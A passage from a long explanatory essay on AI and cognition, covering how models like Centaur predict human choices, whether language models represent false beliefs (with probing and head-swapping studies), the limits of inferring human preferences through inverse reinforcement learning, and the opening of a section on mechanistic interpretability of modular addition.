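The zero for limited memory is easy to defend, since Centaur can recall 256 digits. The zeros for updating and planning are more doubtful. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that Centaur's weights don't change during the task and that nobody gave it an explicit way to combine the odds with the planets' values. But its internal activity changes as the record gets longer, and that activity could include updating values or planning. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the Othello network, although nobody had built one into it. To find out whether Centaur plans, researchers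 would need to locate something in its activity that encodes a planet's value, change it, and see whether the choice of rocket changes as it would if Centaur were planning.

Binz's team compared Centaur's activity with the brain activity of 94 people doing a version of this task. They trained simple linear models to predict the brain scans from the network's activity, and the predictions were better with Centaur than with Llama. Orr and colleagues suspect that this is only because Centaur is better at predicting which buttons people will press. The detailed results fit that suspicion, since the predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which helps control the right hand, the one participants used to press the buttons. Binz's team also suggests that Centaur's success at predicting choices may explain the motor cortex result.

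Da Pelo and colleagues also got general-purpose models to write out patterns of brain activity that closely resembled real ones, with correlations of up to 0.93. But the prompt included an example pattern, and they acknowledge that part of the resemblance may come from the models reproducing the example's overall shape. Neither study shows that a language model and a brain reach a choice by the same steps. So on a model-based account, it is still an open question whether Centaur understands the people it predicts. Binz and colleagues hope to examine Centaur's internal representations in future work.

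### What scientists can learn from it

Even a model that imitated people perfectly might not help psychologists understand them, because psychologists would then have to explain the model as well. Bowers and colleagues argue that it is unclear what theoretical insight would follow if Centaur did behave like a human. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a model of behaviour "sans cognition", since it contains no hypothesis about mental mechanisms.

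*Not Even Wrong* gives two reasons why this matters. First, a theory should rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn that pattern if it were in the data. Second, a theory should help scientists learn from its failures. If the Rescorla–Wagner rule fails, a psychologist might suspect that people learn faster from wins than from losses, and give each its own α. If Centaur fails, the fault could lie in the data, the training method, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion weights.

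Binz's team had shown that Centaur doesn't predict everything equally well. In one experiment, participants guessed the moves of either a human or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur, like the participants, predicted the human players well (64% correct) and the artificial players badly (35%). This partly answers Orr and colleagues, because the finished model does have human-like limits. But those limits presumably come from its training data, and the same network could learn to predict artificial players if someone trained it on them.

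The team has a better answer in a study of how people choose between two products. Participants see whether each of four experts, who differ in reliability, rated each product good or bad. The team asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the participants' choices. One suggestion was that people choose the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7 on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises extra settings, where lower is better.

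Centaur scored 72.5. The gap told the researchers that the remaining errors weren't all random, because another model could predict some of them. They looked at the ten choices where Centaur beat the rule by most. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So people weren't using the best expert only to break ties. The team replaced the rule with a blend:

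score = σT + (1 − σ)N.

N is the number of good ratings. T is a weighted sum of those ratings, in which the most reliable expert's counts as 1, the next as 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.125. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a person favours the more reliable experts. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

Unlike Centaur, the blend is easy to follow, so a psychologist can see which change would reverse a choice and why. For a person with σ = 0.9, product A scores 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.21 because experts 1 and 4 like it. Product B scores 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.09 because experts 2, 3 and 4 like it, so the person will probably choose A. If expert 4 disliked A, A's score would fall to 1.00 and the person would probably choose B.

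This is one small study, with fewer than 100 participants. The team also designed the blend after looking at some of the choices they then scored it on, so a new group of people would be a better test. Still, the study shows that scientists can learn about people from a model they don't understand. Centaur predicted people well enough for the team to see which of the simple rule's errors were worth investigating, and it didn't have to think like a person to do that. Centaur doesn't explain these choices itself, but the team used its predictions to help find a model that does.

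The method depends on having human data to explain. In *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Binz told BBC Science Focus that he also hopes to use Centaur where there isn't any, for example in studies that could damage participants' mental health. Nobody could compare those simulations with real people to check whether Centaur was as wrong as it was with the 256 digits.

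## Do language models that pass false-belief tests represent what others believe?

Centaur often predicts which button a person will press, but that doesn't show it represents what the person believes. Psychologists use a short story, the Sally-Anne task, to test whether children can do this. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

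The right answer is the basket, because Sally thinks the marble is still there. Children start to answer correctly at about age four. The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If she had watched Anne move the marble, a child could correctly answer "the box" just by remembering where the marble was, without thinking about Sally. Because she didn't, that shortcut gives the wrong answer, so psychologists usually treat the right answer as evidence of theory of mind.

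Another shortcut is to always name the first place. A careful test therefore includes stories in which Sally sees the move, so that always answering "the basket" is wrong half the time. But a language model has been trained on many such stories, and it might have learned a rule like "if the object moves while someone is out, name the first place" without connecting it to what people see or think.

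In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children. Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, caused a model to fail. Adults sometimes fail altered versions too. Melanie Sclar and colleagues later wrote a program that generates stories by varying who enters, leaves, talks and moves things, and used it to search for stories that models would find hard. GPT-4o got 9% of these right and Llama-3.1-70B got none, but because the stories were selected for difficulty, the scores don't show how well the models usually do.

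### How newer models do

Models have improved a lot since then. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 made no mistakes on the Sally-Anne task, or on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where she believed the object was, while GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12–35%.

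De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had seen his. The models passed most of these stories, but nearly all the models failed two kinds: those with transparent containers and those where the object was *on* something instead of in it. For example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view, so he has no reason to search the chest. Claude's summary of its reasoning called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

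That looks like a model matching the story to a familiar type. De Haan and colleagues disagree and suggest the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room. They may be right about why the models fail, but working out what a person can see is a large part of working out what that person believes.

The results are less impressive for smaller models that have to answer immediately. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with public weights. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word after "David thinks the wine is in the". In half the stories, the character saw the move. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably responded to whether the character had seen it. The best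 model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average was 56.4%, not far above guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

The same study separated the effect of wording from the effect of what the character knew. Both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" when someone is wrong. This effect was about as strong in people as in the typical model, so patterns in language could explain it. But whether the character had seen the move made a much bigger difference to people than to any of the models. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, so their results don't rule out that a larger model could do better using patterns in text.

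Tests based on stories also don't require a model to interact with anyone. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models in games against programs that adapted to them. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to more sophisticated opponents and outscored people. In another game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Models scored higher when asked to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. So a model can get better at a game that supposedly requires reading an opponent's mind without predicting the opponent accurately.

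### Reading a belief from a network's activity

Researchers have studied the internal workings of language models to find out how they pass false-belief tests. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on the attention heads of a small model, Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and for each head trained one probe to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor would think it was true. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. On most heads, the probe for Noor's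 belief did no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers it was right more than 80% of the time.

This is harder than it sounds. There are four cases:

| | "It contains almond milk" | "It contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | she agrees | she disagrees |
| Noor doesn't see it | she disagrees | she agrees |

Each probe can only add up weighted inputs and apply a cut-off. A probe with only two inputs, whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement names, could get at most three of the four cases right. So the network had probably already combined the two facts into something like "Noor would agree".

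Even so, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts stating that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. A probe of the activity at each colour word could perfectly distinguish words describing Anna's belief from words describing the real cup. The researchers then found the part of that activity that controls which colour the model names, and replaced it with the same part from a prompt about another colour. A replacement that changed the model's answers about Anna's belief worked almost as well for questions about reality. The part that controlled the answer therefore didn't encode whether the colour was Anna's belief or the cup's real colour, although the probe could read that distinction from nearby activity.

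Zhu and colleagues then intervened by pushing the activity of selected heads in the direction that their probe associated with "Noor thinks so, but it isn't true". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while pushes in random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%, so the push may have partly biased the model towards treating characters as mistaken. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of stories for which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose from 31% to 58%.

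### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

These experiments show that a model can represent and use a character's belief, but they don't show whether it does so through a mechanism specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* by comparing beliefs with other things that can go out of date.

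In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In a matched story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows the truck. The answer to both is Elm Avenue. If Alice watches the move, or the photographer takes the picture afterwards, the answer is Juniper Lane.

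The third version is a few lines of Python code. Suppose a list called a contains the numbers 3 and 5. The command b = a.copy() makes a separate copy, so if the program later changes the 3 in a to a 9, b still contains 3. The command b = a only gives the same list a second name, so the same change also appears in b. The copy is like Alice after she drives away, and the second name is like Alice watching the move, although nothing in the program sees or thinks.

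The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers. They took the output of one head on one prompt, put it in place of the same head's output on another, and measured how the answer changed. By choosing the pairs carefully, they could tell what kind of information the head carried:

1. In the first prompt, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it. The answer is Elm Avenue.
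2. In the second, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and Alice sees it. The answer is again Elm Avenue.
3. If a head simply carries the answer, moving its output from the first prompt to the second should make no difference.
4. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should shift towards the truck's old location in the second story. That is Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

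Another set of pairs kept Alice's belief out of date in both stories, or up to date in both, and changed only the answer. For each swap, the researchers calculated

score = (z_predicted − z_correct) after the swap − (z_predicted − z_correct) before it.

Here z is the raw score the model gives a possible next word, before converting the scores into probabilities. "Predicted" refers to the answer the swap should produce if the hypothesis is right. If Juniper Lane goes from 5 points behind Elm Avenue to 1 point behind, the head scores 4.

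The heads that signalled an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29–35, and those that carried the answer were mostly in layers 36–46. Only five heads were in both groups for the belief stories. When two prompts differed in both respects, the sum of each head's two separate scores predicted its combined effect almost perfectly (correlation 0.98). The model therefore seems to detect whether Alice's version has diverged from the world, then retrieve the old or new location accordingly. When the researchers removed the signal of divergence just before the last few layers, heads in those layers that had mostly attended to the old location attended more to the current one.

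### How much the three tasks share

The divergence heads were largely the same in all three tasks. Across all heads, belief scores correlated at 0.87 with scores for Python code and at 0.76 with scores for photographs. The closer match with code is odd, because the photograph prompts used nearly the same stories as the belief prompts.

Two tasks could use the same heads in different ways, so Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the heads' signal was interchangeable between tasks. They chose 22 heads that mattered for divergence in the belief stories. For each task, they calculated the average difference in these heads' activity between outdated and up-to-date versions, then added this difference, or direction, to the heads' activity during another task. On belief prompts, the direction from photographs shifted the model towards the other answer by 23.2 points, slightly more than the 20.9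 points from the belief direction. The direction from code shifted it by 15.6 points. Shuffling the directions among the heads removed nearly all of the effect.

The exchange worked less well the other way. This table gives each shift as a percentage of the shift that the task's own direction produced:

| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
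| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

If the three tasks used exactly the same signal, every figure would be close to 100%. A direction from Python barely changes answers about photographs, so the shared signal is only part of what these heads carry. But the top row matters most for theory of mind, because it shows that a signal unrelated to minds can change the model's answer about what Alice thinks.

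These results count against the idea that the model only recites memorised stories about people in rooms, because a memorised story about Sally wouldn't help with a Python list. They don't rule out that the model uses a very abstract template. Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates and one code template, and didn't test the complicated plots that earlier models failed on. They also say they haven't excluded circuits specific to belief.

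Their method could easily have missed one. They swapped the outputs of heads only at the last word of each prompt, just before the model answers. By then the model may already have computed that Alice was too far away to see the truck move. That step depends on facts about people and eyesight, and neither a photograph nor a list requires it.

### How models choose between versions of the facts

Steele and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. After finding that the stored colour had no label marking it as belief or reality, they examined the model's activity at the end of the question, just before it names a colour. They found that part of this activity selects which version to report. When they transplanted that part from a prompt about somebody's belief, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. It never named the colour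 from the other prompt, so the transplant had changed which version the model reported without transferring a colour. Deleting this part in one model, OLMo-2-7B, reduced accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

They also tested beliefs that the model had to infer. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model completes "Carol thinks the cup is" with "blue". Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. The model's answer therefore depends on what a character saw, at least when the story states it outright. In the stories about Adu's flower and the transparent containers, the reader has to infer what the character can see.

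Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends the result beyond belief. A flower can be red in reality but purple in a painting, in a film, or yesterday. The researchers trained an intervention to control which version a model reported in one of these cases. It also worked on the others, and belief was not specially separated from them.

One result seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on language models. In one of the system's studies, the prompt tells a small model, Pythia-1B, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. Deleting a single attention head cut accuracy on questions about such beliefs from 86% to 34% and did little other damage. Deleting three different heads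 made the model much less accurate on questions about where the final really was.

Wang and colleagues call these "belief heads", but they compared questions about belief only with questions about reality. A head that mattered equally for questions about what a photograph shows would have given the same result. The prompt also states what James believes, so the model can answer by copying "Los Angeles". The heads may matter for copying, which many tasks unrelated to belief also require.

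### Does the human brain work this way?

In people, a brain region behind the right ear, the right temporoparietal junction, looks more specialised. Sahin and colleagues cite brain scans in which it responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. In a 2022 study, its activity also carried information about what someone believed but didn't depend on whether the belief was true.

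The divergence heads in Qwen do almost the reverse. They register whether a version is out of date, largely regardless of whether it belongs to a person, a photograph or a program. If theory of mind is whatever this brain region does, Qwen doesn't seem to have it, or at least nobody has found it there.

But the two kinds of evidence are hard to compare. A brain scan shows that a region is more active during one task than another, while Sahin and colleagues changed individual components and measured the effect on the answer. People could also have a general system for noticing outdated information, which a comparison between belief and photograph tasks would miss because both would use it equally. Some researchers doubt that the photograph task is a fair match, and ask whether the difference reflects working memory instead. As with Block's Martians, a different internal process doesn't by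 itself show a lack of understanding.

### Is a general mechanism enough?

On one reading, Sahin and colleagues have explained the models' success without attributing to them any understanding of minds. A photograph can be out of date too, but Alice's belief also combines with her desire for lunch to send her to Elm Avenue, and a phone call from Bob would change it. Someone who grasped only that her information is old would miss both of these facts. The failures with transparent containers fit this reading, since the models that failed seem to react to an object moving while someone is away, whether or not that person can see where it went. However, these were not the models Sahin and colleagues studied, and nobody has checked whether the same mechanism causes the failures.

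On the other reading, understanding a false belief involves keeping an outdated version of the facts separate from the current one. A shopkeeper uses the same arithmetic for money as for apples, but this doesn't mean she fails to understand prices. A general mechanism might even be evidence of understanding, if understanding means covering many cases with one rule. On a model-based account, understanding depends on having the right representation and using it, and the interventions suggest that these models do both in simple stories. The representation would then be of *Alice's belief* because of its connections to what she has seen and what she will do.

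Some evidence supports those connections. Changing what Carol saw changed the answer about what she thinks. When Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found for beliefs to questions about what a character would do next, accuracy in the false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%. When the model had to infer a belief from an action, accuracy rose from 22% to 38%. The gains were modest, and most answers were still wrong.

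The second reading seems better to me as an account of what false-belief tests measure, but it makes passing them a smaller achievement.

The Sally-Anne task has one absent character and two locations, so a model can pick the answer using only a signal that the character's information is out of date.

Sahin and colleagues' divergence signal wouldn't be enough if Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue, Carol last saw it on Juniper Lane, and Bob has since moved it to Oak Street. Both women's beliefs are out of date, so the model also has to keep track of who saw what. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism that could help. When a story has Bob pouring beer into a jar and Carla pouring coffee into a cup, the model links each character, container and drink, then uses those links to find the right drink when a question names the character and container. Sahin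 and colleagues suggest that their signal and this lookup may be parts of one process, but they leave stories with several locations or several believers to future work.

Researchers could also run the swapping experiment on a story in which Alice has driven away but can still see the truck in her mirror. If the divergence heads signalled that her belief was out of date anyway, they would be responding to her departure. If they became active only after a van blocked her view, that would be much better evidence that the model represents what Alice believes.

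## Can a machine work out what people want from what they do?

What people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. Alice drives to Elm Avenue because she wants lunch and thinks the food truck is there. A machine could predict her route from her habits alone, but to help her it needs to know what she wants, especially in situations she has never faced before.

The standard method for inferring what people want from what they do is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, the machine starts with somebody's behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains it. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust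 explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, which learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and hills, and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%.

The machine needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. A driver who takes the slower of two roads may like the view or may have misjudged the traffic. A machine that assumes she always picks the road that suits her best will conclude that she likes something about the slower one.

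### Any behaviour fits any want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could do without such an assumption and learn both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. They describe her behaviour as a policy π, which says what she does in every situation, and her wants as a reward function R. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

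p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a woman always picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for chocolate | Reward for vanilla | How she chooses | General form |
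|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants it and chooses well | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | (p_g, R_π) |
| She dislikes it and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | (−p_g, −R_π) |
| She doesn't care and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | always takes chocolate | (p_π, 0) |

The last column shows how to build the same explanations for any behaviour. R_π gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so under R_π, if she trips on the stairs, she wanted to trip. The planner p_g chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, −p_g chooses the one with the lowest, and p_π ignores rewards.

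Watching her for longer wouldn't settle what she wants. Suppose she pays £2 for chocolate when vanilla is free, but refuses to pay £4. This suggests that chocolate is worth about £3 more to her than vanilla. But her choices fit equally well with her disliking chocolate, enjoying losing money, and always picking the option she likes least. If chocolate scores −3, each pound lost scores +1, and free vanilla scores 0, then chocolate for £2 scores −1, so she buys it. Chocolate for £4 scores +1, so she takes the vanilla. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because what she says is more behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every possible situation, which is more than Centaur or any other predictor of human choices could provide.

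A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Suppose the flavour she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. An assistant that always serves chocolate loses nothing if she wants chocolate and 2 if she doesn't. One that tosses a coin loses 1 on average either way, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. More generally, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

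### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can compute the policy by running one on the other, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant. The habit explanation contains the policy and hardly anything else, so K(p_π, 0) is at most K(π) + c. It is therefore within 2c of the simplest explanation possible, and the same reasoning works for the other two in the table. A further problem is that anyone can reverse both the wants and the planner of any explanation by adding two minus signs. A sensible account of a person is thus hardly simpler than one on which she wants the exact opposite.

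These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but they would have to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to include a person's biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include how much of each price is due to bias, which can't be determined from the prices alone. This argument is plausible but remains a conjecture. Even without it, simplicity would not single out the sensible explanation, because the reversed one would be about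 as simple.

A commenter on *Learning human preferences*, a later post by Armstrong, objects that goals make behaviour easier to describe. When hockey teams switch ends for the second period, nearly all their movements change, but we can still describe each team as wanting to score in the other's net. This is a good reason to expect any efficient description of a team to include goals, but it doesn't show which goals, because a team that wanted to lose and always chose the worst plan for losing would play the same way. Dennett holds that a chess program wants to protect its queen if we can predict its moves by assuming that it does. He avoids this problem only by also assuming that the program is rational.

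### What remains uncertain when the planner is known

Most researchers simply assume a planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much remains ambiguous under the three most common assumptions. One is that people always choose the best action. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, is that they make mistakes, but make costly ones less often:

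probability of action a ∝ exp(β Q(a)).

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a and then acts as well as possible, and β measures how reliably she chooses. If she picks chocolate 90% of the time and β is 1, chocolate is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than vanilla. The remaining assumption is that people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied.

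Even if the assumption is correct, more than one reward function usually fits. Suppose a man can watch television at home, which is worth 6 to him, or walk to a shop and eat chocolate there. The walk is worth 0 and the chocolate 10, but a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much. Going to the shop is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so he goes. He would do exactly the same if he enjoyed the walk (9) and didn't care about the chocolate (0). In general, behaviour stays the same if the reward for each step changes to

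R′ = R + γΦ(next) − Φ(now),

where γ is the discount (0.9 here) and Φ assigns any number to each place. In the example, Φ is 10 at the shop and 0 elsewhere.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes. Skalse and Abate prove that under either of the two assumptions that allow for randomness, all the reward functions that fit the behavior rank every possible policy in the same order. If the machine assumes perfect choices, it still learns which policies are best, but may rank the others wrongly.

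Problems arise when the machine applies what it has learned to a new situation. Suppose the man becomes less patient, so that later rewards count for only half. If he was going out for the chocolate, it is now worth 5 to him and he stays at home, but if he was going for the walk, he still goes. A change in the environment can have the same effect. Suppose a shop sells mystery tubs that are equally likely to contain chocolate or vanilla, and a customer's choices show that a tub is worth 5 to her. She might value chocolate at 10 and vanilla at 0, or the other way round. If the shop then puts chocolate in 90% of the tubs, a tub is worth 9 to her in the first case and 1 in the second.

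Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny change in the discount can make the machine's prediction wrong. Another reward function that fits the man's trips is −900 for the walk and 1,010 for the chocolate, because −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9. If the discount drops from 0.9 to 0.89, this total falls to −1.1, and the machine would wrongly predict that he stays at home. However small the change, some of the reward functions that fitted before will now imply completely different choices. These worst cases require extreme rewards like those above. A machine could exclude such rewards, but that would mean assuming something about what people want.

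More observation does help here. If the customer's choices show that a tub is worth 5 at even odds and 9 when 90% of tubs are chocolate, only one pair of values fits, 10 for chocolate and 0 for vanilla. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward function up to a constant. The ambiguity is therefore milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, which remains even if the machine knows what a person would do in every environment.

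Developers who train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers also face the milder problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of answers people compared.

### What a wrong assumption costs

People don't really choose by any of these formulas, so it matters how badly a wrong one misleads the machine. Skalse and Abate find that Boltzmann rationality tolerates some errors. With the wrong β, every value comes out too large or too small by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Even if a person's mistakes follow a different pattern, the machine will still work out what is best for her, provided she takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Assuming perfect choices offers no such protection. None of the three assumptions guarantees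 a roughly correct answer if the machine is even slightly wrong about the discount or how the environment works.

The condition about mistakes fails when someone usually does what is worse for her. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. Psychologists have found that people tend to discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

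−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than doing nothing. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

What she does next depends on her planner. If she sticks to her original plan, she joins and exercises. If she doesn't foresee changing her mind, she joins and goes home, and if she does foresee it, she never joins. A machine that saw her join and go home, and assumed that she discounts consistently, would have to conclude that she likes owning a gym membership. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, observing her behaviour and knowing which of these planners she uses still isn't enough to work out what she would do if she weighed the future consistently, which is probably what someone trying to help her would most like to know.

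### Looking inside the person

Perhaps the machine should examine the brain that produces the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this can help, and give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The cards alone make that unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be judging his hand by the odds, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and be judging his hand by his confidence.

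Alice's choice fits both stories, but the stories involve different algorithms. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read her algorithm would know which story was true.

However, this works only because the variables in the algorithm have names like "chance of winning", and the parts of a brain have no such names. *Learning human preferences* divides the problem into two steps. The first is to find the algorithm behind the behaviour. Many algorithms could produce the same behaviour, and favouring simpler ones helps to choose between them. The second is to label the algorithm's parts as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". There are many ways to do this too, but favouring simpler labellings leads to bad answers. The simplest may label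 almost the whole brain an action selector, leaving no role for preferences, because this avoids having to specify the boundaries between parts.

Suppose researchers found a signal in the chocolate eater's brain that rises when she sees chocolate, and she chose at random when they suppressed it. This would be good evidence that she wasn't choosing out of a habit that ignores how she values the flavours. But the same parts and connections could mean that the signal is a liking and she picks what she likes most, or that it is a dislike and she picks what she likes least.

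Most people would say that a state that reliably makes someone seek out chocolate just is a desire for chocolate. That seems right, and it is enough to reject the reversed explanation. But it is an assumption about what wanting is, and nobody could discover it by examining the brain. It also doesn't settle the gym case. One state makes the woman join the gym and another makes her go home, so both count as desires, and someone still has to decide which one she is failing to act on.

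*Learning human preferences* suggests adding further assumptions of this kind, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting mean anger. With enough of them, the label "preference" might fit only things that clearly are preferences. Armstrong doesn't know whether a few would be enough or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate.

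### How people manage it

If a friend reaches for a jar on a high shelf and misses, people still conclude that she wanted the jar. People make such judgements all the time, and they mostly agree. Rawat and Rust describe research that models this ability as inverse planning, in which an observer asks which wants and beliefs, including false beliefs, would lead a sensible person to act this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can work out what others want from what they do. Their theorem applies to people as well as machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and can't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* never imply what *ought* to be.

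Engineers can build the same assumptions into a machine, as Google did when it inferred travellers' preferences from the routes they chose. A language model may also learn many of them from text, where people often describe what others want and when they are being foolish. But the text is also an observation, and to treat it as correct, the machine has to assume that people are usually right about each other.

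The assumptions work well enough for many purposes. Rawat and Rust report that economists have fitted such models to one group of people in a field experiment and accurately predicted how another group would respond to a change. But a successful prediction can't show that a model has correctly identified what people want, because the reversed explanation leads to the same prediction.

Shared assumptions are least useful where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked people about a well-known puzzle about risky choices, respondents disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

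Suppose the woman with the gym membership asks a machine to manage her spending. The machine should keep paying, and perhaps book her a class, if she wants what she planned when she joined, but it should cancel if she wants what she chooses at the door. Her friends might disagree about which of these she wants even if they knew everything she had ever done and had a complete map of her brain.

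## How much of a neural network's mechanism have people recovered?

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network they have trained, whereas nobody has a complete map of a human brain. They can also rerun the network as often as they like and change any part of it. This access has let researchers work out nearly everything that one small network does.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after 9 is 2. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Given 70 and 60, the network should return 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained the network on 30% of them, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too,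 so it wasn't just a lookup table.

A programmer would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too big. The network found another method:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes 360° × k × a / 113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 14 and full turns removed, 70 becomes 242.1° and 60 becomes 156.1°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
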